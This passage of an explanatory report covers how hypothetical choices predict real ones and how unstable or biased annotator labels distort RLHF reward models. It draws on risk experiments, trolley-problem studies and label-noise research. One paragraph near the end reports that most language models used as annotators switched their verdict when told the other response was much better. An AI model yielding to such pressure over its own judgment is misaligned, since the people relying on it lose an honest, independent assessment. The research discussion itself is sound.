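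Probability weighting explains some of this. With Klingebiel and Zhu's γ of 0.78 for readers, a very small probability that becomes five times as large gets about 3.5 times the weight. If each payment removed the whole risk, she should then offer about $350 for the larger reduction. This is less than $500 but far more than $130, so something else must also lower her answer. She may have no feel for the difference between 1 and 5 in 10,000 and name an amount that seems reasonable for a bit more safety.

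People tend to neglect the size of a risk reduction, but they care a great deal about whether it brings the risk to zero. Tversky and Kahneman expect people to value a cut from 1 percent to zero more than a cut from 2 percent to 1 percent. With the same γ, the cut to zero is worth about 1.4 times as much as the other, although both prevent the same number of accidents. In line with this, people judged insurance that halved the probability of a loss to be worth less than half the price of insurance that eliminated it.

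Wording can create the impression of zero risk. Tversky and Kahneman describe an unpublished study by Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Lichtenstein about a vaccine that lowers the chance of a disease from 20 percent to 10 percent. People found the vaccine more attractive when it was described as giving full protection against one of two equally common strains than when it was described as working in half of all cases. A developer asking about road safety could likewise describe a sensor as preventing half of all collisions with pedestrians, or as giving complete protection against the half that happen at night. She should expect the second description to make her users look willing to pay more for safety.

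## Do hypothetical choices predict choices with real consequences?

Someone who says in a survey that she would pay more for a safer car doesn't have to buy one. Economists call the difference between people's answers to an imagined choice and their behaviour when the same choice is real "hypothetical bias". To judge how much the bias matters, a developer needs to know whether it changes the average answer, the ranking of individuals, or both.

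As with the differences between risk tasks, someone learning values from hypothetical answers can correct for a shift that is the same for everyone, but not for a change in the ranking. Most studies compare averages, often between separate groups of people, so they can't show whether a person's hypothetical answer predicts that person's real choice.

### Hundreds of dollars

Holt and Laury used a price list with payoffs below $4, and also tried it with every payoff multiplied by 20, 50 or 90. Most of the 212 participants filled in the list four times: with the original payoffs in real money, with large hypothetical payoffs, with the same large payoffs in real money, and with the original payoffs again. They had to give up their winnings from the first round to enter the one with large real payoffs, and nobody declined.

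| Payoffs | Safer option pays | Riskier option pays | Average safe choices, hypothetical | Average safe choices, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | $2.00 or $1.60 | $3.85 or $0.10 | not tested | 5.2 |
| 20 times | $40 or $32 | $77 or $2 | 4.9 | 6.0 |
| 50 times | $100 or $80 | $192.50 or $5 | 5.1 | 6.8 |
| 90 times | $180 or $144 | $346.50 or $9 | 5.3 | 7.2 |

People hardly reacted to larger payoffs when the money was hypothetical, but when it was real, they became more cautious with each increase. Only 18 people faced the largest payoffs, so the average for that group is imprecise. Six of them refused any chance of ending up with $9 and took the riskier option only in the last row, where it was certain to pay $346.50.

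In 1979, Kahneman and Tversky defended hypothetical questions by assuming that people often know how they would behave in a real choice. Holt and Laury conclude that people don't know this when the stakes are high, and that they usually underestimate how far they will go to avoid risk.

The economist Glenn Harrison and his colleagues objected that participants had always made the choices with large real payoffs after those with small ones. In their own experiment, people made an average of 5.3 safe choices with the original payoffs and 6.4 when they moved on to payoffs ten times as large. A separate group that started with the larger payoffs averaged 6.0, so the order explained about a third of the increase.

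Holt and Laury accepted the criticism and ran a new experiment in 2004, in which 168 students each saw only one version of the list. With the original payoffs, students made an average of 5.6 safe choices for hypothetical money and 5.7 for real money. With payoffs 20 times as large, the averages were 5.7 for hypothetical money and 6.7 for real money. Hypothetical bias therefore grew from almost nothing to one row of the list when the stakes rose from a few dollars to a few dozen dollars.

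This is a problem for anyone who wants to describe a person by a single r, because the usual formula implies that she switches in the same row whatever the scale. In their first paper, Holt and Laury fitted a more flexible formula, in which the equivalent of r depends on the payoff x:

r + a(1 − r)x^(1−r), with r = 0.269 and a = 0.029

The formula gives a relative risk aversion of 0.30 at $2, 0.58 at $40 and 1.21 at $180. It fits the real choices well in the range tested, but a developer shouldn't extend it to someone's savings. At $50,000 it gives 58, which means a person would refuse a coin flip that would either double her $50,000 or lose her more than about $600.

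### The same people, paid and unpaid

Ninety-three of Holt and Laury's participants filled in the list at 20 times the original payoffs both hypothetically and for real money. Of these, 44 were more cautious with real money, 42 made the same number of safe choices, and 7 were less cautious. A developer who added one safe choice to everyone's hypothetical answer would get the average about right but would make the predictions less accurate for the 49 participants who were no more cautious with real money.

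Still, 42 exact matches is many more than chance would produce. Holt and Laury report how many people made each number of safe choices, and those figures imply that only about 15 percent of people, or 14 of the 93, would match if their hypothetical and real answers were unrelated. The hypothetical answers therefore did carry information about individuals. We can't tell how much they would carry after a month, because these participants filled in both lists in one session and could remember what they had chosen.

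Clatterbuck and colleagues cite Holt and Laury's experiment under the heading "Hypothetical choices don't predict actual choices". The heading is stronger than their evidence, which is about averages. They also make the more practical point that laboratory experiments usually pay out one of the participant's choices, whereas an AI assistant that asks its user a few questions during setup presumably won't. They therefore expect the user's answers to be even less valid than laboratory answers.

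### When payment makes little difference

Larger studies have since found that payment often has no detectable effect. *On the (Ir)Relevance of Monetary Incentives in Risk Preference Elicitation Experiments* (Hackethal, Kirchler and colleagues, 2020) reports an online experiment in which 1,727 people completed four tasks, including Holt and Laury's list. The participants were clients of a German bank, professional investors, and students in Innsbruck. Some received only a fixed fee, and others also received their earnings from one task chosen at random.

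Four tasks and three groups gave 12 comparisons, and 10 showed no systematic difference. The two exceptions were on Holt and Laury's list, where students and professional investors were slightly more cautious when real money was at stake. Unpaid participants didn't rush through the tasks or contradict themselves more often, so they don't seem to have been careless.

These results conflict with Holt and Laury's less than they first appear to. The highest payoff on the list was about €46 for the investors and a quarter of that for the students, and Hackethal and colleagues say that they can't draw conclusions about high stakes. Holt and Laury also found no significant bias at small stakes. People may be quite good at predicting their own choices when the stakes are small, and worse when they are large.

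Brañas Garza, Estepa Mohedano and colleagues (2021), in *To pay or not to pay*, tried a short version of the list in Honduras, Nigeria and Spain. According to Fitzgerald (2024), in *Identifying the Impact of Hypothetical Stakes on Experimental Outcomes and Treatment Effects*, their equivalence test showed that people made about the same number of safe choices with and without payment. An equivalence test can provide evidence that a difference is too small to matter, while an ordinary test can only fail to find one. Older evidence is less reassuring. In a 1999 review of many kinds of experiments, Fitzgerald counts 36 studies that compared hypothetical with real stakes, and in 26 of them the stakes changed the typical result on at least one measure.

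Fitzgerald also warns against inferring too much from equal averages. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a warning makes people more careful. With real money, the warning raises the average number of safe choices from 5 to 7. With hypothetical money, the average is 6 whether or not people see the warning. If half of the participants see it, the overall average is 6 with both kinds of money, so comparing the two would show no hypothetical bias. But a developer who tested the warning only with hypothetical money would conclude that it doesn't work.

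Fitzgerald reanalysed three experiments that varied both the stakes (real or hypothetical) and a second factor. The bias that hypothetical stakes caused in the average response was sometimes a poor guide to the bias in the second factor's effect, and in some cases the two biases had opposite signs. This matters for much of the research on wording, because a framing effect is a difference between responses to two versions of a question. An experiment that finds the same average response with and without payment doesn't show that the framing effect is also the same.

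### Saying what one would pay

Hypothetical bias is easier to find when researchers ask people what they would pay for something. *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias* combines 462 results from 87 valuation studies and concludes that people say they would pay about twice as much as they actually do. Estimates vary widely, and Fitzgerald cites two meta-analyses that put the overstatement at 35 percent and 200 percent.

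Overstating willingness to pay by a factor of two could easily change what an agent buys. Suppose a woman says she would pay $100 to lower her chance of dying this year by 1 in 10,000, and her agent is considering a $50 safety feature with that effect. If she overstates by a factor of two, the feature is worth exactly its price to her. If she overstates by 200 percent, it is worth only about $33 to her, and the agent should not buy it.

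The direction of the bias also depends on the question. Hypothetical gambles for large sums make people look less cautious than they are, but questions about safety features make them look more cautious if they overstate what they would pay for safety as they do for other goods. An agent that took both kinds of answer literally could put its user's savings in a fund that was too risky and buy safety equipment she didn't want for her car, and no single correction for caution would fix both mistakes.

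Penn and Hu (2018), in *Understanding hypothetical bias*, compared 131 studies to find out why some surveys have less bias than others. The bias was smaller when people chose between options with different features and prices, when they believed that their answers could affect a real decision, and when researchers asked how certain they were. It was also smaller after "cheap talk", a short warning that respondents tend to exaggerate. Auctions, which many researchers trust more than ordinary questions, didn't reduce the bias much.

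### Five mice and one mouse

Hypothetical and real choices are easier to compare when the stakes are money, which an experimenter can pay out, than when they are moral harm. In the trolley problem, for example, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it to a track where it will kill one, and nobody can run that experiment. *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets, 2018) reports a substitute experiment at Ghent University.

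Students first completed an online questionnaire with ten hypothetical dilemmas similar to the trolley problem. They rated how appropriate it would be to sacrifice one person for the sake of the larger group, on a scale from 1 to 5. One to two weeks later, 192 of them came to the laboratory, one at a time. Each student saw an electroshock machine connected to two cages, one with five mice and the other with a single mouse. Before starting a 20-second countdown, the experimenter explained that when it ended, the machine would give the five mice a very painful but nonlethal shock, unless the student pressed a button to send the shock to the single mouse instead.

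No mouse was shocked when the timer reached zero, and another experimenter immediately told the student so. A separate group of 83 students answered the same ten dilemmas, then read a description of the cages and said whether they would press the button.

In the laboratory, 16 percent of students did not press the button, while 34 percent of those who only imagined the situation said they would not press it. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.017). It is also striking because refraining took no effort in the laboratory, where even a student who froze for 20 seconds counted as having refrained.

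Answers to the ten dilemmas predicted what students said they would do about the mice, with an odds ratio of 2.14, where 1 would mean no relationship. The odds ratio for what students actually did was 1.35, which was not statistically significant. Measures of empathy and psychopathy didn't predict the real choice either, although they often correlate with answers to trolley problems. But students who had approved more of sacrificing one for many had fewer doubts about the real choice and felt less uncomfortable, and those of them who pressed the button did so sooner.

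The laboratory version was partly hypothetical too, because students were unsure whether the shock was real. Afterwards, they rated how sure they had been that no shock would come. Only 12 had been completely certain, but the average was 55 percent, so a typical student thought a shock about as likely as not and was choosing under risk. Bostyn and colleagues reply that most students felt very uncomfortable, and that the results were the same when they excluded the most sceptical students.

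### The argument over the mice

In 2019 the journal that had published the experiment printed four commentaries, along with a reply from Bostyn and colleagues (2019).

In the most damaging commentary, two psychologists at Tilburg University pointed out that a significant relationship in one group and a nonsignificant one in another don't show that the groups differ. When they tested the difference between the two odds ratios directly, it wasn't significant. Bostyn and colleagues conceded this, but replied that the test had less than a 50 percent chance of detecting a medium-sized difference, because they hadn't designed the study for it. They still thought their laboratory sample was large enough to show that the dilemmas don't predict real behaviour. By their calculation, it had a 97 percent chance of detecting a relationship as strong as the one in the hypothetical group.

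The study's own result suggests a much lower figure for statistical power. An odds ratio of 1.35 with a z-score of 0.83 implies a 95 percent interval from about 0.7 to 2.7. That range includes both no relationship and a stronger relationship than in the hypothetical group. An experiment with this much uncertainty would detect a true odds ratio of 2.14 only a little more than half the time. The study therefore leaves open whether answers to trolley problems predict what people do.

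Two Harvard psychologists reanalysed the same data. The students had rated both options in each dilemma, making the sacrifice and refusing to, and the psychologists subtracted one rating from the other. The resulting score came close to predicting the real choice, and did predict it by a more lenient, one-tailed test. Bostyn and colleagues objected that the subtraction treats the two ratings as equally variable, which they weren't, and that their original analysis had already included both. The Harvard psychologists also argued that trolley problems are good for comparing cases, for example to study why people approve of diverting a trolley but not of pushing a man in front of it, and that nobody should expect them to work as a personality test.

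In *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, Colman, Gold and Pulford doubted that mice can stand in for people. In their earlier experiment, participants could save five children in a Ugandan orphanage from losing a meal by making another child lose a meal instead. In Britain, 91 percent said they would do it and 80 percent did. In China, 73 percent said they would and 49 percent did. People were therefore less willing to sacrifice one for five when the choice was real, the opposite of the result with mice.

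Bostyn and colleagues replied that the meals were a gift from the experiment, so the children gained overall whatever the participants chose, and that the children were on another continent and would miss the meal weeks later. These differences are real, and they mean that anyone correcting hypothetical answers about harm needs to know what kind of harm is involved to decide even the direction of the correction.

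The mouse experiment has a related mismatch. The ten dilemmas were about people, and often had the participant harm someone directly, while the laboratory choice involved a button and a nonlethal shock to animals. A weak relationship between the two may be little evidence about hypothetical answers in general. Bostyn and colleagues anticipated this objection and argued that the mismatch can't explain their finding, because the same dilemmas did predict the hypothetical choice about mice. But that argument holds only if the dilemmas' relationship to the hypothetical choice differs from their relationship to the real one, and the data don't establish that difference.

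The remaining commentary defended hypothetical dilemmas on other grounds: few people will ever face a trolley problem, but everyone judges the people who do, and dilemmas reveal the standards they use to judge. Bostyn and colleagues agreed with most of this. The argument is relevant to self-driving cars because a person who reads about an accident judges what the car did but has no decision to make.

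No student answered both versions of the mouse dilemma, which matters more to a developer than any of these objections. We know that the two groups differed on average, but not whether a student's answer about pressing the button predicts what that same student would do. An assistant that asks its user about a decision before making it would rely on that kind of prediction, and the ten trolley problems are a poor substitute for testing it directly.

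### Swiss voters and German employers

The best evidence in favour of vignettes comes from Switzerland, where voters used to decide on immigrants' applications for citizenship. In *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior*, Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto (2015) described invented immigrants to survey respondents, measured how much each attribute changed support for naturalisation, and compared the results with the effects of the same attributes in the real votes.

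Hainmueller and colleagues tested vignettes in ordinary prose and conjoint designs, which list each person's attributes and vary them independently. The most accurate design showed respondents two immigrants side by side. On average, its estimates were within 2 percentage points of the attributes' effects in the real votes. For example, if an attribute reduced support for applicants by 10 points in the real votes, a survey estimate within 2 points would put the reduction between 8 and 12.

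This is encouraging for value learning, because people also choose between two options side by side when they compare outputs for a reward model. But the match is between effects in two populations, and the survey took place years after the votes, so we can't tell whether any particular respondent would have voted as she answered. The result supports using comparisons to learn which considerations matter to the public, but it doesn't test whether they predict what individual users would choose.

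Hypothetical choices predicted real ones much less well in another comparison, although its design was in some ways stricter. Forster and Neugebauer (2024), in *Factorial Survey Experiments to Predict Real-World Behavior*, sent 3,002 invented applications to German employers who were advertising apprenticeships, and recorded which applicants the employers invited to an interview or a test. Eight weeks later, they asked the same employers to complete a survey. The 480 who did each saw eight nearly identical applicants, with a short cover letter, a CV and a school certificate, and decided whom they would invite.

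The applicants' names suggested different ethnic backgrounds, and some applicants had dropped out of college. Forster and Neugebauer expected the survey to predict the effect of dropping out better than the effect of ethnicity, because employers can more easily admit to caring about education. They also expected better predictions from employers who made an effort and didn't try to give socially acceptable answers. Neither expectation held, and the survey corresponded poorly with real hiring for both characteristics in every group of employers they examined.

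It is unclear why the Swiss survey succeeded and the German one failed. Real employers compare an applicant with everyone else who applied. Some may have filled the position or overlooked the email, but Forster and Neugebauer had to count their silence as a rejection. In the German survey, employers saw eight applicants and had nothing else to attend to. Only 16 percent of the employers completed it, though they resembled the full sample in location, company size and other observable characteristics.

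### When to trust a hypothetical answer

Hypothetical choices probably predict real ones better when the two are closely alike. Clatterbuck and colleagues recommend making questions about risk as similar as possible to the choices the AI will make. The Swiss result also supports this, since respondents judged the attributes that had mattered in the votes. The German survey suggests that similar descriptions aren't enough. Its applicants looked almost exactly like the real ones, but employers read about them in different circumstances.

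Experience with a choice should also help people predict what they would do. Bostyn and colleagues suspect that people misjudge how they would act in a trolley problem because they have never been in one. The lottery results fit this idea, since most people have often spent a few dollars but rarely gambled a few hundred. But the German recruiters chose between applicants for a living, so experience doesn't guarantee a good prediction either.

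There is less evidence about social pressure. People may refuse to shock an imaginary mouse partly because refusing makes them look kind, as Bostyn and colleagues also suggest, and asking about sensitive matters in private is sensible. But Forster and Neugebauer tested most directly whether reducing social pressure improves predictions, and they found no improvement.

By these standards, an assistant can put some trust in a user's statement that she would pay $20 more for a longer layover on a route she flies every month. She knows the airport, the sum is small, and the question is nearly the same as the decision. The job question from the Health and Retirement Study is at the other extreme. Hardly anyone has received a job offer with even chances of doubling or cutting their lifetime income, and the stakes are far larger than in any of these experiments. If Holt and Laury's pattern continues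 at that scale, people who accept the job in the survey would often turn down a real offer.

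## What happens when unstable answers become training data?

Developers seldom train AI models on risk vignettes. In standard RLHF, as *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes it, an annotator instead compares two responses to a prompt. The prompt might ask how to invest an inheritance, with one response recommending government bonds and the other recommending shares. Such responses usually give no probabilities, and the annotator is judging a choice about someone else's money.

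Some findings about lotteries don't apply to an annotator who isn't given odds. She has no stated probabilities to overweight, and the description-experience gap doesn't arise in its usual form. Findings about how people answer questions in general can still apply. People may answer differently on another day, with another wording, or when they score options instead of choosing between them. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, lists order effects, short-sightedness and risk aversion among the biases that could influence annotators. So an annotator's attitude to risk can still get into the data, for example if she rejects shares because they sound dangerous.

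### Errors that cancel out and errors that don't

Suppose people prefer response A to response B by 0.5 on a reward model's scale when nothing distorts their choices. By the Bradley-Terry formula, 62 percent of them choose A. If careless annotators flip 30 percent of the labels (the recorded choices) at random, A's share falls to 0.7 × 62 + 0.3 × 38, or 55 percent. Now suppose the annotators are careful, but the wording of the instructions makes B more attractive and lowers the difference by 1, to −0.5. Then only 38 percent choose A.

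| | Labels for A | Fitted difference in score | Chance that most of 100 labels favour A | Chance that most of 1,000 labels favour A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 62% | 0.50 | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 30% random flips | 55% | 0.20 | 81% | 99.9% |
| Wording shifts everyone by −1 | 38% | −0.50 | 0.4% | almost 0 |

If fewer than half of the labels flip at random, the flips weaken the measured preference but don't reverse it. A developer can compensate by collecting six or seven times as many labels. But if the wording has shifted everyone's answers toward the wrong ranking, more labels only make the developer more certain of that ranking.

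Experimental evidence supports the optimistic half of this. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports a test with 300,000 labels, 33.6 percent of them flipped by random noise. Performance followed the same trend as with clean labels, though slightly less tightly. The theory behind the test predicts that noisy labels need more comparisons before the trend appears.

Errors that push all the labels in the same direction are easy to miss. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) tests robustness to "systematic noise", but this noise moves each label up or down with equal probability, so it has no overall direction. Repeatable results don't rule out a shared error either. For *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark about advertising in AI responses, researchers repeatedly split the human answers into random halves and compared the preferences they estimated from each. The reliability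 was about 0.97, which is good evidence that random errors had cancelled out. But anything that influenced all the annotators in the same way would have affected both halves.

### Asking the same annotator again

Researchers can measure how stable these choices are by asking people to make them again. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared responses to their own past ChatGPT queries, and ten of them repeated 75 comparisons three days later. They preferred the same response 68 percent of the time. The figure was 74 percent when they had first called it "much better" and 59 percent when they had called it "slightly better".

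Ten people are too few for a precise estimate, but the choices don't look arbitrary. Participants could also answer that the two responses were about the same, so random answers would have matched their first choices less than half the time. Still, a developer collecting the labels three days later would have received a different answer in about a third of the cases.

The researchers then trained and tested their reward model only on the clear preferences. This made the labels more reliable but removed the close calls, which are the most informative.

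### Scoring the same thing twice

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many labels don't record a preference. They searched two public datasets for cases where the same person had scored nearly the same thing twice.

In the first dataset, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), 1,500 people from 75 countries talked to 21 language models and scored the responses from 1 to 100. In the second, *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people scored the same 150 prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 100. They saw only what a user might ask an AI, without any response.

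Ghafouri and colleagues counted a pair of scores as inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points. By this standard, 19.9 percent of 683 similar pairs in PRISM and 35.7 percent of 673 in PluriHarms were inconsistent.

Both figures include a good deal of reasonable behaviour. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM had identical responses, so in the other 71 people may have liked one response better. The PluriHarms figure comes from seven pairs of prompts, and Ghafouri and colleagues considered one prompt more harmful than the other in four of them. The numbers in their appendix imply that participants gave the more harmful prompt the higher score, as the researchers expected, in about 106 of the 240 inconsistent pairs.

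The other three pairs of prompts are better evidence because the two prompts in each pair make essentially the same request. Across these prompts, the two scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7 percent of 281 score pairs.

| Subject of the request | Average harm score, first wording | Average harm score, second wording | Scores more than 30 points apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |
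| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a reactor's safety systems | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |

Participants contradicted themselves about as often over the app as over the reactor. Their changes on the app went in both directions, and the average moved by only 1 point, compared with 15 points for the reactor. A larger sample would average out the inconsistency on the app but would not remove the shift on the reactor.

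The severity of the second problem depends on whether the two reactor prompts really mean the same thing, which only one researcher judged. One participant scored them 100 and 0. One prompt mentions ignoring alarms, and the other mentions maximizing power output while suppressing automatic shutdowns. A reader who knows little about reactors might find the first more worrying.

### Four kinds of answer

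Ghafouri and colleagues sort answers into four types, because they think a developer should treat each differently:

- A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no opinion but has to give one. One PRISM participant scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Developers should exclude such answers or give them less weight.
- A constructed preference is the kind that Slovic described, put together on the spot. Someone gave the same neutral response about whether Kanye West is a good role model an 87 and a 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other. The answer contains some information, but the developer should find a better way to ask.
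- A measurement artifact comes from a flaw in the task or a lapse of attention. One participant gave a 47 and a 1 to a response that only repeated the question. The developer should fix the task or screen the annotators.
- A genuine preference is a real attitude, and developers can train on it. It may still be unsettled, as with a participant who gave a 63 and an 85 to a response that agreed with a political opinion.

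The idea of a non-attitude comes from the political scientist Philip Converse. In 1964 he reported that, on several political issues, people's answers to the same question at different times were only weakly correlated, which suggested that many of them had no opinion on those issues.

Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in PRISM in which a person had scored the same response from the same model at least 15 points apart. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artifacts and 1 as a genuine preference. Because the sample was small and excluded steady answers, the 57 percent classified as non-attitudes should not be read as the share of non-attitudes among training labels.

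The classification also relied heavily on the subject matter. Ghafouri and colleagues reasoned that nobody could have a real preference about a greeting, so they counted all 18 inconsistent scores for generic exchanges as non-attitudes. But in PRISM, people often scored several responses together, using a slider that didn't show the number. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of scale adds some noise. A person could also give the same greeting a high score next to three poor responses and a middling one next to three better ones, so the scores would vary even though the person's ranking made sense every time.

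Consistent answers can be misleading too. If one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, each could answer the same way every time, and the developer would be averaging two different things. Something like this may have happened in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), where annotators used a five-point scale to rate how similar two responses were. When they saw a pair again with the order reversed, no rating changed by more than one point. Yet agreement between annotators on overall similarity was only 0.37, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

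### Removing the inconsistent annotators

A developer might want to leave out annotators who are less consistent than others. Ghafouri and colleagues tried this with the harm scores. They grouped the prompts by theme, such as privacy or child harm, and compared how much each person's scores varied within a theme with how much they varied in random selections of the same person's scores. People whose scores varied less than expected counted as consistent. The more consistent half gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average.

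Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five people at random and recorded whether most of them considered a prompt harmful, using 50 as the cutoff. They report that removing the inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict for 18.6 percent of prompts.

Their appendix suggests a smaller effect. Using only the more consistent half changed the verdict for 17 of the 150 prompts (11 percent), and using only the less consistent half changed it for 11 (7 percent). The 18.6 percent appears to be the sum of the two. Li and colleagues also chose the prompts so that nearly two-thirds were in the middle of the harm range, where a verdict is easy to reverse. In a dataset with more clear-cut cases, the same filter would probably change fewer verdicts.

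The filter may remove the wrong people, because it doesn't use repeated answers. Someone who rates a worried parent's question about child harm differently from a predator's looks inconsistent, while someone who gives every prompt on the subject a 90 looks consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model. A developer who filtered answers about risk this way could end up with a more cautious AI without any evidence that people wanted one.

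### Swapped choices

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested whether annotators notice when someone changes their answers. The method, called choice blindness, involves secretly swapping a person's choice. In the original choice blindness experiments, people chose between photographs of faces and noticed only 13 percent of the swaps at the time.

Wu recruited 50 annotators, who each compared 20 pairs of AI responses. After ten of the comparisons, they had to justify their choice on a page that showed only one response, under a heading that said they had selected it. On four of those ten pages, the response was the one they had rejected. The annotators objected to 18 of the 200 swaps and missed the other 91 percent. One participant, who had compared two responses about why Lucifer is called the morning star, praised the one she had rejected as specific and accurate, although it contained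 factual errors.

Wu sees this as evidence that annotators' preferences depend on how researchers elicit them. But the swap came after the first choice, so failing to notice it doesn't show that the choice was arbitrary. The swap tests whether people remember an unfamiliar text, and whether they trust their memory more than the page in front of them. Someone can choose carefully between two paragraphs and forget a moment later where she read each one.

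The written justifications support this reading. In 34.5 percent of the swaps, the justification matched the response the participant had originally chosen, even though she didn't object. In 35.5 percent, it was too vague to match either ("Good response. I like it"). The participant clearly defended the response she had rejected in only 21 percent.

Ordinary annotation also doesn't involve a swap, since companies record the first click and keep it. A researcher would have to show people the same pair again to find out whether that click was arbitrary, which Wu leaves for future work. The closest available evidence is the 68 percent agreement after three days, which suggests that first choices are unsteady but not arbitrary.

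The pairs in Wu's study came from HH-RLHF, a public training dataset of comparisons from the AI company Anthropic, and participants agreed with the existing labels only 56 percent of the time. Some of this disagreement must come from unsteady answers, but some may come from real differences between people.

### Training on corrupted labels

Wu also trained reward models on 160,800 pairs from HH-RLHF after randomly swapping some of the labels, and measured the effect on accuracy and reward margin. Accuracy is the share of new pairs in which the reward model scores the response people preferred higher than the one they rejected. The reward margin is the average difference between those two scores.

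In a reward model with 86 million parameters, the margin halved when about 16 percent of the labels were wrong. In a larger model with 2 billion parameters, it halved at about 33 percent. The smaller model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10 percent of labels swapped and by 4.5 points with 30 percent, so a developer who monitored only accuracy could easily overlook the shrinking margin.

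In the worked example, randomly flipping 30 percent of the labels reduced the fitted difference from 0.50 to 0.20 but did not change the order. Accuracy depends only on the order, so random flips should reduce it much less than they reduce the fitted difference.

A smaller margin can still lead to worse behaviour. Wu generated 64 responses to each of 200 prompts and had each reward model pick the best. According to a reward model trained on the original labels, the picks got worse as the share of swapped labels rose. At 50 percent, where the labels contain no information, the picks were no better than random. This decline did not show in the corrupted reward models' own scores, because the highest score rises when there are more responses to choose from.

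Wu then reversed labels selectively instead of at random. Reversing the 30 percent of pairs with the largest margins left the reward signal largely intact, but reversing the 30 percent with the smallest margins nearly destroyed it. This is troubling because people are least consistent on close calls, as in the studies of kidney allocation. But annotators who waver over a close call should get it wrong about half the time, whereas Wu reversed every one, so the experiment is a better model of a wording that pushes all close calls in the same direction.

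The problem remains when AI models replace the annotators. Wu had 15 language models compare responses and then told them, falsely, that they had preferred the other one. Nine almost never accepted this. But when Wu described their choice correctly and added that the other response was much better, the median model changed its answer 91 percent of the time. Most of these models are at least a year old, so newer ones may be harder to sway.

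### The annotator's state of mind

Working under the same conditions can also lead annotators to make the same error. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that a label may reflect the annotator's mood, attention or stress as well as the two responses being compared. They call whatever part of this influence remains in the reward model's learned preferences "rater state bias".

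Let p₀ be the share of annotators who would normally prefer response A. If a fraction f of the labels comes from people under strain, and strain changes their probability of choosing A by δ, the share becomes

p = p₀ + fδ

Suppose annotators would normally split evenly between A and B, but 20 percent of the labels come from people under strain, which makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose A. The share of labels favoring A then rises from 50 to 53 percent, and the reward model scores A about 0.12 higher than B.

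Training can then magnify this small difference. RLHF usually includes a penalty, weighted by λ, that keeps the model close to its starting point. Under ideal optimization, an extra 0.12 in reward multiplies the odds of producing A rather than B by exp(0.12/λ). If λ is 0.1, the odds more than triple.

Averaging would not remove the shift even if all the annotators worked independently. When annotators share conditions, a large sample also contains less information than it seems to. If 1,000 people work in teams of 200, and answers within a team correlate at 0.1, they provide about as much information as 48 independent people. A developer would therefore have trouble measuring the shift precisely.

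Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk expect people under strain to favour responses that immediately validate a user's feelings and take longer to suggest practical help. They have no direct evidence for this hypothesis, but they cite evidence that content moderators and safety labelers, who do related work, often see disturbing material with little support.

A proposed audit would use 200 prompts, divided equally among trauma, loneliness, neutral questions and borderline safety cases. The auditor would collect at least five responses to each prompt from every model and measure how early and how strongly each response validates the user's feelings. If strained annotators shaped a model, it should validate feelings early and strongly on the distressing prompts but only weakly on the neutral ones.

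The audit could find the pattern without identifying its cause, because a developer could also have deliberately made the model especially warm towards distressed users. To identify the cause, researchers would need the annotators' own records, to see whether a person's choices change as she reads more disturbing material. The same records could show whether an annotator who has spent the morning reading about accidents prefers more cautious advice in the afternoon. Frey and colleagues suspected that a passing state of mind also affected choices in their lottery tasks.

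### Can a better model of the errors solve the problem?

Some might reply that statisticians can already model complicated errors, so developers should improve the noise model instead of worrying about whether labels are real preferences. Much of this is right. If people without an opinion answer at random, their labels pull the score difference towards zero, which does little harm if nobody cares about the difference. Ghafouri and colleagues also accept that a developer can reasonably treat choosing A in three contexts out of four as a weak preference for A.

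*When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that a 10 percent increase in flipped labels can reduce a model's win rate by 30 percent. Unlike methods that assume every label is equally likely to be wrong, the paper's method estimates a separate probability of error for each comparison. It bases this estimate on the length of the responses, how predictable their text is to a language model, and how far apart their scores are. If the estimated probability is above one half, training can push the model away from the response that the annotator chose.

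In principle, this could correct the wording shift in the worked example, but it is hard for the developer to know that there is something to correct. If 38 percent of labels favour A, people may really prefer B by 0.5, or they may prefer A by 2, with 66 percent of the labels flipped. Both explanations fit the labels equally well, so the developer needs other information or an assumption to choose between them. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) describes learning from errors that vary between items as an open challenge.

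Other methods model the annotators. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), for example, varies how rational the training procedure assumes them to be. *PEBS* (Raj, 2026) corrects for differences in how people use a rating scale. It converts the ratings of someone who scores everything between 60 and 80 differently from those of someone who uses the whole range, and it applies a conversion close to the average to people with few ratings. This reduced prediction error by 8.6 percent on PRISM and 9.7 percent on PluriHarms, the datasets that Ghafouri and colleagues examined.

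But Raj also proves that the correction can't change which response wins, as long as each person's scores rise with the reward model's. It stretches and shifts a person's scale but keeps the order, so if a wording has reversed everyone's order, the correction won't fix it.

According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), comparisons of two responses can't reveal the underlying mix of preferences when annotators differ, and researchers need rankings of at least three responses.

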